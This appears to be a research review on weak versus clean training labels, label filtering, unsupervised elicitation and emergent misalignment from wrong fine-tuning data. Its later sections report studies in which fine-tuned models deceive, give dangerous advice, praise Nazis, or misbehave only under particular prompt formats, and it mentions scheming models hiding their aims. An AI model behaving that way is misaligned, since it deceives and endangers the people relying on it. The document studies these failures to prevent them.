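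### What the accuracy figures leave open

Mallen and Belrose measured accuracy on questions much like those in the training data. The student's best average accuracy was 88%, and results typically varied by one to three points between runs. In the code reviewer example, the target concept and the human simulator give different labels for only 2% of snippets, and a difference that small could easily go unnoticed. The mixture with the best accuracy is not necessarily the best for selecting the target concept.

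The researchers also chose their clean examples without looking for distinguishing ones, except when they used uncertainty sampling. If 2% of the questions were distinguishing, the 135 clean labels in the best mixture at 257 units would include fewer than three distinguishing questions on average, with a 7% chance of none. Developers who spent half their money on clean labels could still have almost no evidence for choosing between the concepts.

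Human errors could also move the boundaries. If the student can predict people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, extra weak labels from people could make the student worse, and developers should stop buying them sooner.

None of the tests could measure reliability above 99%, because the benchmarks contain too many errors. Mallen and Belrose say that clean labels might matter more at that level because they settle borderline cases, or might matter less if the student already has a prominent and accurate concept of the task. The tasks were all yes-or-no questions, and it is unclear how far the results extend to long answers or reinforcement learning.

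A summary of the paper by its authors warns about models that scheme, meaning that they deliberately hide their real aims. In such a model, a policy of misleading its developers on some inputs might have more prior support than answering honestly. A commenter called the work a great first attempt but wanted tests on difficult tasks where models act as agents, and perhaps experiments with human labellers.

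### Spending a real budget

A team can't copy the boundaries at 64 and 1,024 units, because they depend on the task, the student and the labellers. It can find its own by spending part of its budget on measurement. Suppose a team has 500 units for the code reviewer's model, where an expert label or a flaw planted in working code costs one unit and an ordinary reviewer's label costs a tenth of a unit.

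| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Expert and reviewer labels for the same 100 random snippets | 110 |
| 40 planted flaws to test the reviewers | 44 |
| 1,000 reviewer labels for training | 100 |
| 146 clean labels for training, 100 of them on distinguishing examples | 146 |
| 100 more distinguishing examples for the final check | 100 |

The 100 expert labels in the pilot can serve as a validation set. The team trains the student on 250, 500 and then all 1,000 reviewer labels, and scores each version against the expert labels. If accuracy is still rising quickly, more reviewer labels may be worth buying. If it has levelled off, the rest of the money should go to expert labels. With 100 validation labels, a score near 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the pilot can detect only large changes. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) describes a more formal version of this step, which fits a curve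 to a model's improvement as labelled data grows and uses it to divide scarce labels between fine-tuning the model and correcting its estimates.

A random pilot reveals little about the pattern of the errors. The reviewers in the example mislabel 1.4% of snippets, so there is a 24% chance that 100 random snippets contain no mistake at all. Planted flaws are more informative. If reviewers miss 28 of 40, the team learns that the reviewers have a blind spot and what kind of code triggers it.

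Better instructions may make labels more accurate before the team buys any for training. Hakimi and colleagues got more accurate labels from GPT-5.2 by replacing one broad question with two narrow ones: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays the group negatively. With the broad question, GPT-5.2 labelled comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile 29 points more often than people did. With the two narrow questions, the gap was less than one point. Reviewers might also label more accurately if the team asked them where each input comes from and whether the code checks it.

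The team next needs to find distinguishing examples to send to the experts. Besides planting flaws, it can collect code whose flaws were discovered only after release. It can also ask some reviewers to look specifically for security problems, which helped greatly in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. Snippets on which these reviewers disagree with the ordinary ones are good candidates, and each costs only as much to find as a few weak labels.

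Uncertainty sampling could miss the most important cases. A student that has learned to predict reviewers will label a subtle flaw "secure" with high confidence, because a reviewer would call it secure. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on AI labels made more of their mistakes with high confidence than those trained on human labels. None of the four methods they tested for choosing which comments to label was reliably better than random selection, although the researchers had already narrowed the pool to comments about immigration.

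The more weak labels the team uses, the more clean ones it needs. The 1,000 reviewer labels include about 20 on distinguishing examples, of which 14 are wrong and 6 are right. For an ideal learner that assumes a 5% rate of random error, this surplus of 8 wrong labels adds about 24 nats in favour of the human simulator. Overcoming that and a prior barrier of 6.9 nats would take 11 clean labels on distinguishing examples, or 83 if there were 10,000 reviewer labels. Real networks seem to learn much less from each example, which is a reason to buy 100 clean distinguishing examples and to stop buying reviewer labels once accuracy levels off.

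The clean training set also needs secure code. If every expert example contained a planted flaw, the student could learn to call any snippet of that style insecure. The other 46 clean labels could go to the same snippets without the planted flaws. The team should also cover several types of flaw. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that spreading a labelling budget across tasks, with more labels for tasks where the model was less confident, matched or beat more complex selection methods.

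After training on the reviewers' labels and then on the clean ones, the team tests the student with new distinguishing examples, including types of flaw that the training set left out. If training has selected the human simulator, the student will get nearly all of them wrong. A middling score may mean that it applies the target concept only to the types of flaw it trained on. If it gets all 100 right, the team can be 95% confident that its accuracy on examples like these is at least 97%. Showing 99% accuracy with the same confidence would take about 300 correct answers without an error, and the whole 257-unit budget could not buy that many clean labels.

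The team may also want to know how the student performs on average, for instance what share of its new code is insecure. Cheap labels can help here as long as experts correct them. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive how often to buy the expensive rating as well as the cheap one:

p = √[(c_weak / c_clean) × E / (V − E)]

Here c_weak and c_clean are the two prices, E is the average squared difference between the cheap and expensive ratings, and V is the variance of the expensive ones. If half the code is insecure, V is 0.25. With reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time and cost a tenth as much as experts, the experts should check about 26% of the snippets. If the reviewers are wrong more than about 23% of the time, their labels aren't worth using for this purpose, and the experts should check everything. The method uses the experts'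 labels to estimate the reviewers' average error and subtracts it, so the final estimate stays unbiased even when the errors follow a pattern. To choose p, the team needs a rough value for E, which it can take from the pilot.

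## Labelling only easy or trusted cases, and using no labels

The code reviewer's team could get correct labels for hard cases by paying experts or planting flaws. For some tasks, even experts can't supply them. People with doctorates or studying for them get some specialised physics questions wrong up to 40% of the time, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). Developers who still want clean labels can train only on cases that people can judge, discard weak labels that look unreliable, or have the model label the data itself.

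### Training on easy cases

Easy-to-hard generalization means that a model trained only on easy examples also improves on hard ones. Hase and colleagues measured it mainly with Llama 2 70B, on questions that ranged from primary-school science to university-level science. They compared the model's accuracy on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or none:

SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

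This measure, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), works like the PGR, but its baseline is the model's own accuracy with no examples instead of a weak supervisor's accuracy. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, even with only ten examples in a prompt. This held for six measures of how hard people find a question, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps.

When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the same money on easy data more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions. In a test on university-level science, easy data was also better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On university questions, the SGR was 74% after training on examples for 13-year-olds and 57% after training on examples for 8-year-olds.

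Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples encourage the model to answer using a general concept of truth, which applies at any level of difficulty. But they could only test questions that people had already answered reliably. On those questions, "what an expert would say" is also correct, so the results would look the same if training had selected that concept instead.

A later study found much less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated questions by how hard they are for language models. They collected the answers of thousands of models to six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

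P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two are equal and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The researchers divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. The models improved mainly on groups close in difficulty to the one they were trained on. When the difference in difficulty was larger, in either direction, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning.

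Most correlations between difficulty for models and difficulty for people were weak, and some were negative. A set of questions that people find easy may therefore cover a wide range of difficulty for a model, which could explain why Hase and colleagues saw so much transfer. This is encouraging for developers, who can label the questions people find easy and still include some that are hard for the model.

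The training method may also explain part of the difference. Kordi and colleagues used only plain supervised fine-tuning, and their models already followed instructions, so there may have been less left to elicit. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simpler planning problems helped with more complex ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. Transfer was close to zero or negative when the same procedures appeared in a different form. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to find violations of coding rules that software can check, then tested them on harder, human-selected rules. Supervised fine-tuning mainly taught the output format, and the clear gains came from further training on pairs of better and worse answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used labels for easier maths problems to train an evaluator, which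 then scored solutions to harder ones.

### Keeping the labels that look trustworthy

Developers can instead collect weak labels for all their cases and train only on the labels that are probably right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a small network, the trust function, to identify those labels. A weak model, the teacher, first answers questions whose correct answers are known. The trust function learns to predict from the teacher's final activations whether each answer is right. The teacher then answers new questions, and a stronger student trains on the answers that the trust function scores highest.

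For general knowledge, the researchers trained the trust function on one multiple-choice exam and used it on five others. The teacher, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 52.6% on these tests, but 98% of the labels the filter kept were correct. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples.

| Task and student | Before training | Weak labels chosen without the filter | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
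|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 13B | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

In general knowledge and maths, unfiltered weak labels produced most of the improvement, and the filter added about a point or less. The Qwen3 chess student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones. It reached 48.2% when the researchers used each student as the next student's teacher.

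Most of the advantage in the chess result came from which puzzles the filter selected, rather than from cleaner labels. About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the dataset's official answers, and a chess engine often rated the teacher's move as better. Replacing the differing moves with the official answers lowered the student's score slightly, to 43.6%, which was still well above the 39.9% from ordinary correct labels.

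The filter favoured easier puzzles. To test the effect of this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose weak labels at random while matching the filter's mix of difficulty. This raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 22.1% to 24.8%, most of the way to the filter's 25.4%, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 38.1% to 35.9%.

Training a trust function still requires some correct labels. It worked on new datasets with the same question format but became less reliable when the format changed. It also learns the standard of correctness used to label its training data. If ordinary reviewers decide which of the teacher's verdicts on code are correct, the trust function will learn to pick out verdicts that reviewers would endorse.

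Developers can use a small labelled sample from the new task to decide how strict the filter should be. If a share r of the n sampled labels above some cut-off are wrong, the true share above it is, with probability 1 − δ, no more than

r + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

Developers would need about 150 checked labels above the cut-off, with no mistakes among them, to be 95% confident that at most 10% of the kept labels are wrong. In the researchers' demonstration, the method kept 16.1% of the pool at a 10% limit. The limit applies only to the average error rate, so if 2% of the kept snippets have subtle flaws, all of those snippets could be mislabelled without exceeding it.

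Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, judged reliability by agreement instead. They trained a model to check each step of an argument about how switching off one gene affects another. Experiments had established the final answers, but no expert had labelled the steps. The researchers collected six automatic verdicts on each step and used the majority verdict as its label. Three verdicts came from a large model given different background information each time, and three came from smaller models that tried to finish the argument from that step. The smaller models' verdicts depended on how often they reached the right answer.

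Each step then received two scores:

- Agreement is 1 minus the variance of the six verdicts. It is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.86 for five to one and 0.75 for an even split.
- Neighbourhood agreement is the average agreement score of the 20 most similar steps.

Cut-offs on the two scores divided the steps into four groups. Training only on steps that passed both cut-offs used about 62% of the labels and reached an F1 of about 64% on a type of cell absent from the training data, roughly the same as training on every label. F1 combines the share of real effects a model finds with the share of its findings that are real. Adding steps where the labellers disagreed but had agreed on similar steps improved the result.

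The researchers also selected 100,000 of their 351,000 arguments so that the four groups appeared in more equal numbers. This selection scored 64.5%, against 64.0% for the full set. The balanced selection deliberately kept doubtful cases. Even steps that failed both cut-offs sometimes helped, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a minority of them were "hard rather than incorrect".

### Letting the model label its own data

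Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no outside labels at all. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. It gives each possible set of labels the score

U = α × Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model can infer each label from the rest. It is high when all the labels follow one concept that the model already has. It can also be high when every example has the same label, so the method subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to a maths problem as both correct, or each of two replies as better than the other. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and the penalty.

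There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search builds one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label. Give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the other labelled examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent way to label the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
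4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by some amount Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T).
5. Lower T, which starts at 10, and repeat from step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. A change that lowers the score by 10 has a 37% chance of being accepted at first, but only about a 0.04% chance by the thousandth step. After the search ends, the model trains on the final labels or receives them in its prompt.

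Llama models trained on their own labels did about as well as those trained on correct labels. They scored 77.0% at judging maths solutions and 90.9% at recognizing common misconceptions, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models trained on correct labels. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, they scored 68.0%, while models trained on one human label per comparison scored 65.5%.

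Another task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people labelled pairs of posts without contradicting themselves, but they were right on only 60% of the test pairs. On the 48 training pairs, they were right 53.8% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The model reached about 80% accuracy with its own labels, the same as with correct ones, and did much worse with the human labels. Consistent human labels can therefore be worse than no labels when pretraining already favours the right concept.

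In the poem task, the researchers invented a person who always prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model's own labels were no more accurate than chance. The model surely had a concept of poems about the sun, but nothing in the task connected that concept with "better".

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the method worked only because the models could tolerate wrong labels. They flipped correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as the model's own labels, and the model's own labels gave much better results. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that random errors do less harm than a supervisor's natural ones. One explanation is that the model's own labels follow a concept very close to the target, so they select it clearly. Random errors make it less clear which concept the labels follow, and a prompt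 may hold too few examples to average those errors out. If the model's concept differs from the target on the cases that matter, labels that follow it consistently will select the wrong concept just as clearly.

The researchers also trained a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons that Claude had labelled itself, then used that reward model to train an assistant. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so the scores measure agreement with that model's preferences. People still had to describe the goal as "helpful, harmless, and honest", and the researchers say people should check how the model interprets such descriptions.

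### Simpler methods and failed repeats

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) that much simpler methods nearly match these results. In one method, the model labels examples, then labels again with those first labels in its prompt. On the preference task, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompts with correct labels. Standard benchmarks are evidently a weak test of these methods, because so little prompting elicits the right concept.

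The researchers had trouble repeating the original results with the published code. On the preference task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. A developer without correct labels could not have known when to stop. On the misconceptions task, the rule against contradictions leaked information because it grouped answers to a question that were either all true or all false. One obviously wrong answer could then reveal the rest.

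Correct labels also kept their advantage with more than ten times as many examples. Training on them gained about 10 points on the maths and preference tasks, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to near chance.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both the successes and the failures. It proves that a model can improve by making its answers more coherent if its pretrained expectations closely match the process that produced the data. Without outside labels, those expectations determine what the model learns. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent and prominent but wrong.

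### Three stress tests

Benchmarks usually make truth the most prominent difference between examples, contain similar numbers of true and false claims, and ask questions that have answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time.

The experiments tested prompts and linear probes on pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt contained labels that the model had produced in earlier rounds. Some probes used no labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that gives the paired statements "this claim is true" and "this claim is false" confident and opposite scores. Another, based on principal component analysis (PCA), uses the direction along which those pairs differ most. An easy-to-hard probe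 learned from correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

The researchers also trained a single probe on both the labelled easy statements and the unlabelled hard task. They also took a vote among 128 or 256 probes, weighting each probe either by how well it agreed with the rest or by how well it did on the easy statements.

**A feature more prominent than truth.** The model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed most by less than 2.

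One task was to judge whether real political statements were factually correct. Every method except voting among PCA probes gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Another task was to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit. Every method except repeated self-labelling in the prompt gave answers that matched whether the comment was toxic about as closely as whether it was sexually explicit, or more closely.

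**Unbalanced classes.** The models had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones, after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random malicious sequence ranks above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe, which is not trained on the command data, exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one.

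A method without labels searches for a strong division among its training examples. If nearly all of them are safe, the strongest division is probably about something other than safety. Imbalance did not always hurt, however. On maths solutions, two of the probes got worse when all the training examples were correct, but did as well as before or better when all were wrong.

**Questions without a definite answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the value judgments middling scores. They measured this with

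relative confidence = ½Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

This measure is 50% when the two kinds of claim receive the same spread of scores, and approaches 100% when every value judgment gets the same middling score. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well.

The combinations helped on some tests, but none did well on all of them. The best method changed between tests, and without correct labels a developer could not tell which to trust, so Canavan and colleagues call these failures silent. They did not test fine-tuning or OpenAI's confidence loss. Mixing maths with politics is also artificial enough that one probe learned to separate the two subjects. The professor test is closer to real use, since people often tell a model what they or someone they respect believes.

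### What a filter removes

When a training set includes only cases that people judge correctly, "this code is insecure" and "a reviewer would flag this" necessarily give the same label on every case. The labels contain no errors, but no example distinguishes the two concepts, so which one training selects depends on the model's prior support for each.

Other filters remove different parts of the evidence. In the earlier example, reviewers labelled 10,000 snippets, of which 200 had subtle flaws that they missed 70% of the time. The table shows what remains of those 200 under four policies, assuming that reviewers err independently and that the learner's noise model has a 5% random error rate. The last column shows how many correct labels on new distinguishing examples are needed to outweigh both the remaining evidence and a prior barrier of 6.9 nats.

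| Labels that developers keep | Wrong and right labels left on subtle flaws | Net evidence | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from one reviewer per snippet | 140 wrong, 60 right | 236 nats for the human simulator | 83 |
| Only those on which five reviewers agree | About 34 wrong, 0 or 1 right | About 98 nats for the human simulator | 36 |
| Only those on snippets that are easy to judge | None | 0 | 3 |
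| Only the correct ones, found by a perfect trust function | 60 right | 177 nats for the target | 0 |

Requiring reviewers to agree removes most of the wrong labels, but also nearly all the right ones. When five reviewers agree about a subtle flaw, it is almost always because all five missed it. If they shared exactly the same blind spot, requiring agreement would remove nothing. A neighbourhood score would not help either, since the reviewers would also agree on similar snippets.

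A perfect trust function would be far better than a filter for easy cases, because it would keep the 60 flaws that reviewers caught. Whether a real one keeps them depends on its training examples. If those contained only obvious flaws, it had no chance to learn when a verdict on a subtle flaw is right. Developers should therefore check both which hard cases a filter keeps and how accurate the kept labels are.

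Losing the examples that distinguish the concepts is acceptable when the model will face only cases on which the concepts agree, or when developers have evidence that pretraining favours the target. The blog-post task met the second condition, as its correct test labels showed. Filtering is also a reasonable first step when the weak labels favour the wrong concept, since it leaves a much smaller disadvantage to overcome. Filtering alone is a poor choice when mistakes on hard cases would be serious and nobody would notice them.

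### Adding a few checked hard cases

After the filter for easy cases, the ideal learner in the table would need only three clean labels on subtle flaws to favour the target, with a probability of 87%, and a fourth would raise this to 99%. Real networks seem to need more labels, but a few checked cases still have much more effect when there aren't thousands of wrong or one-sided labels to counteract them.

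*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compared translation models trained on sets of equal size, whose easy and hard examples had passed the same quality checks. The models translated 78.7% of technical terms correctly after training on easy examples alone and 89.9% after training on hard ones alone. A set with one quarter hard examples gave 71% of that gain. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models that learned maths from a stronger model also generally did worse with only very easy or only very hard problems than with a mixture. Neither experiment tested competing concepts, and hard examples do not always distinguish between them.

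Some distinguishing examples are easy to label. If a professor gives the wrong answer to a simple sum, anyone can see that "the professor agrees" is true and "this is correct" is false. Developers can easily write thousands of these examples, which could have countered the cue in the stress test. But when developers judge a case correctly, their belief matches the truth, so the case can't separate the two. They would still need some flaws that were planted or found after release.

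Developers with very few such cases should still keep some out of training. Even five held-out cases can reveal that training has selected the wrong concept, although five are too few to measure accuracy precisely.

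## How much wrong data selects an unwanted character

Wrong examples can change how a model behaves on subjects they never mention. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

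The effect depended on what the insecure code implied about whoever provided it, not on the code alone. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, a model trained on the same code behaved normally on the usual test questions if the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting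 a Ponzi scheme.

### A character the model already has

Bad car advice fits at least two concepts, "give bad advice about cars" and "be someone who gives bad advice". A dataset with only car questions can't distinguish them, so the one the model learns depends on their prior support. Pretraining text presumably has many villains and con artists, but few people who are malicious only about cars. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is also easier to find in training than the narrow one.

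Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that the character exists before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so it is more likely to have strengthened an existing character than to have taught a new one. A model rewarded for insecure code sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

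The researchers then looked for the character in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on pretraining text so that it would pick up features that existed before fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and tested each by adding it to the activations.

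One feature controlled misalignment more strongly than the rest. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model in the experiment than in any aligned one.

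Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. It strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and weakened features related to refusing requests and being an assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature to a well-behaved version made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning did. Randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment when added. But only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as likely causes did, and features that strengthened more during fine-tuning were no more likely to cause it.

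### How much wrong data it takes

To find out how much of a dataset must be correct, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 correct and incorrect examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in the code dataset it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. The toxic persona feature rose when only 5% of either dataset was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

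Reversing the effect took far fewer examples. The researchers started with a model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. The most recent examples evidently had more effect than their share of the data, as with clean labels used last. The researchers advise developers to put most effort into checking the data used near the end of training.

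In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o, using 6,000 examples on code, finance, health or law. They varied the share of incorrect examples from 10% to 90% and counted how often the models gave "evil" answers to questions outside the training subject.

| Incorrect share | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
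|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 50% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on insecure code produced no evil answers, whatever share of the data was wrong. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that at least half the data must be correct before models reliably recover, which fits these figures. Their detailed results do not show the tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers that they report when only 10% to 25% of the data was incorrect. With a quarter of the data wrong, the finance, health and law models gave at most one dangerous answer in 100 to questions on their own subject.

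Answer quality did fall. Judges rated 89 of the original model's 100 finance answers "excellent", but only 16 after training on data with 10% obvious errors. With 50% errors the number was 17, so the errors were probably not the main cause. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct data, which would have shown how much of the fall came from fine-tuning itself.

Other experiments found effects with much smaller shares of bad data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical advice into an ordinary instruction dataset and tested whether models under pressure contradicted what they said when asked neutrally. With 1% bad advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% from its original level and Llama-3.1-8B's by 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports substantial dishonesty with 1% to 5% bad data,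 and only partial improvement from reducing that share.

### Why the thresholds differ

The Bayesian account can explain why the share of wrong examples matters, and why it matters more for some errors than others. Suppose a model has two candidate characters, a careful assistant who is rarely wrong and a bad one who is wrong more often. Each wrong example raises the probability of the bad character, and each correct one lowers it. These effects balance at some share of wrong examples, and below that share, more data makes the careful assistant more probable. The error rates in this table are invented.

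| Careful assistant's error rate | Bad character's error rate | Nats that a wrong example adds for the bad character | Nats that a correct example adds for the assistant | Wrong share at which they balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 6.8 | 2.3 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 5.5 | 0.3 | 5% |

Nearly half the data must be wrong to favour the bad character if a careful assistant sometimes makes the same errors, but a quarter is enough if a careful assistant would almost never make them. The threshold drops to 5% for a character who is usually helpful but sometimes misleads people. This may be why dishonesty appears with less wrong data than open malice does, though nobody has tested that explanation.

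The same reasoning predicts that a few bad examples can be enough when there are no good ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the dataset, about 295 examples, had roughly the same effect, but 1% was too little. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, 3,000 examples of insecure code caused no measurable misalignment when combined with 3,000 secure examples.

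Models also differ greatly in how easily they become misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding test questions on the training subject. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The scores had no clear relation to model size. Qwen's low score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which changed fewer parts of that model. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect a loss of general ability.

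Some tests can miss the effect. Most studies use a small set of open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average to the eight most common questions, yet Domingues and colleagues found a shift of 0.18 towards discriminatory answers. For one dataset of wrong maths solutions, the usual score was also zero, but the shift towards deception was 0.31. Ouyang and colleagues took only each model's most likely answer, so they could have missed occasional bad answers.

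Some reported thresholds may also be due to chance. Hu and colleagues say that deception became clear in Llama at about 30% bad data and in Qwen at 2%. But Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Judging from these percentages, the test had about 180 questions, which is too few to distinguish such small differences reliably.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

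A model can also learn to use the bad character only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless chat. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, 22% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. Some answers in this format were misaligned even with 5% insecure code.

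A network could learn this kind of hybrid rule in the code reviewer example, because the good and bad examples look different. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the other recipes were safe. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

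Later training on good data did not completely remove the dependence on context. After 10,000 examples of good chat, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When questions were in the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues measured recovery with ordinary prompts, so some misalignment may have remained undetected after their 120 examples. They also found that a model retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code than one retrained on health advice. Corrective examples should therefore come from the same context as the bad ones.

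### Mistakes and lies

In most of these experiments, the bad data came from models that researchers had told to give wrong or harmful answers. Label errors more often come from people who are hurried or mistaken. Random errors tend to average out, but a consistent human mistake might select a bad character if the model interprets it as a lie.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, none of which had harmful content. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained the model on one level at a time. In mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the mildest errors, and more than 60% were after training on the worst. Across all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the wrong answers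 less probability relative to the correct ones. After training, the model gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still favoured the true ones in multiple-choice questions.

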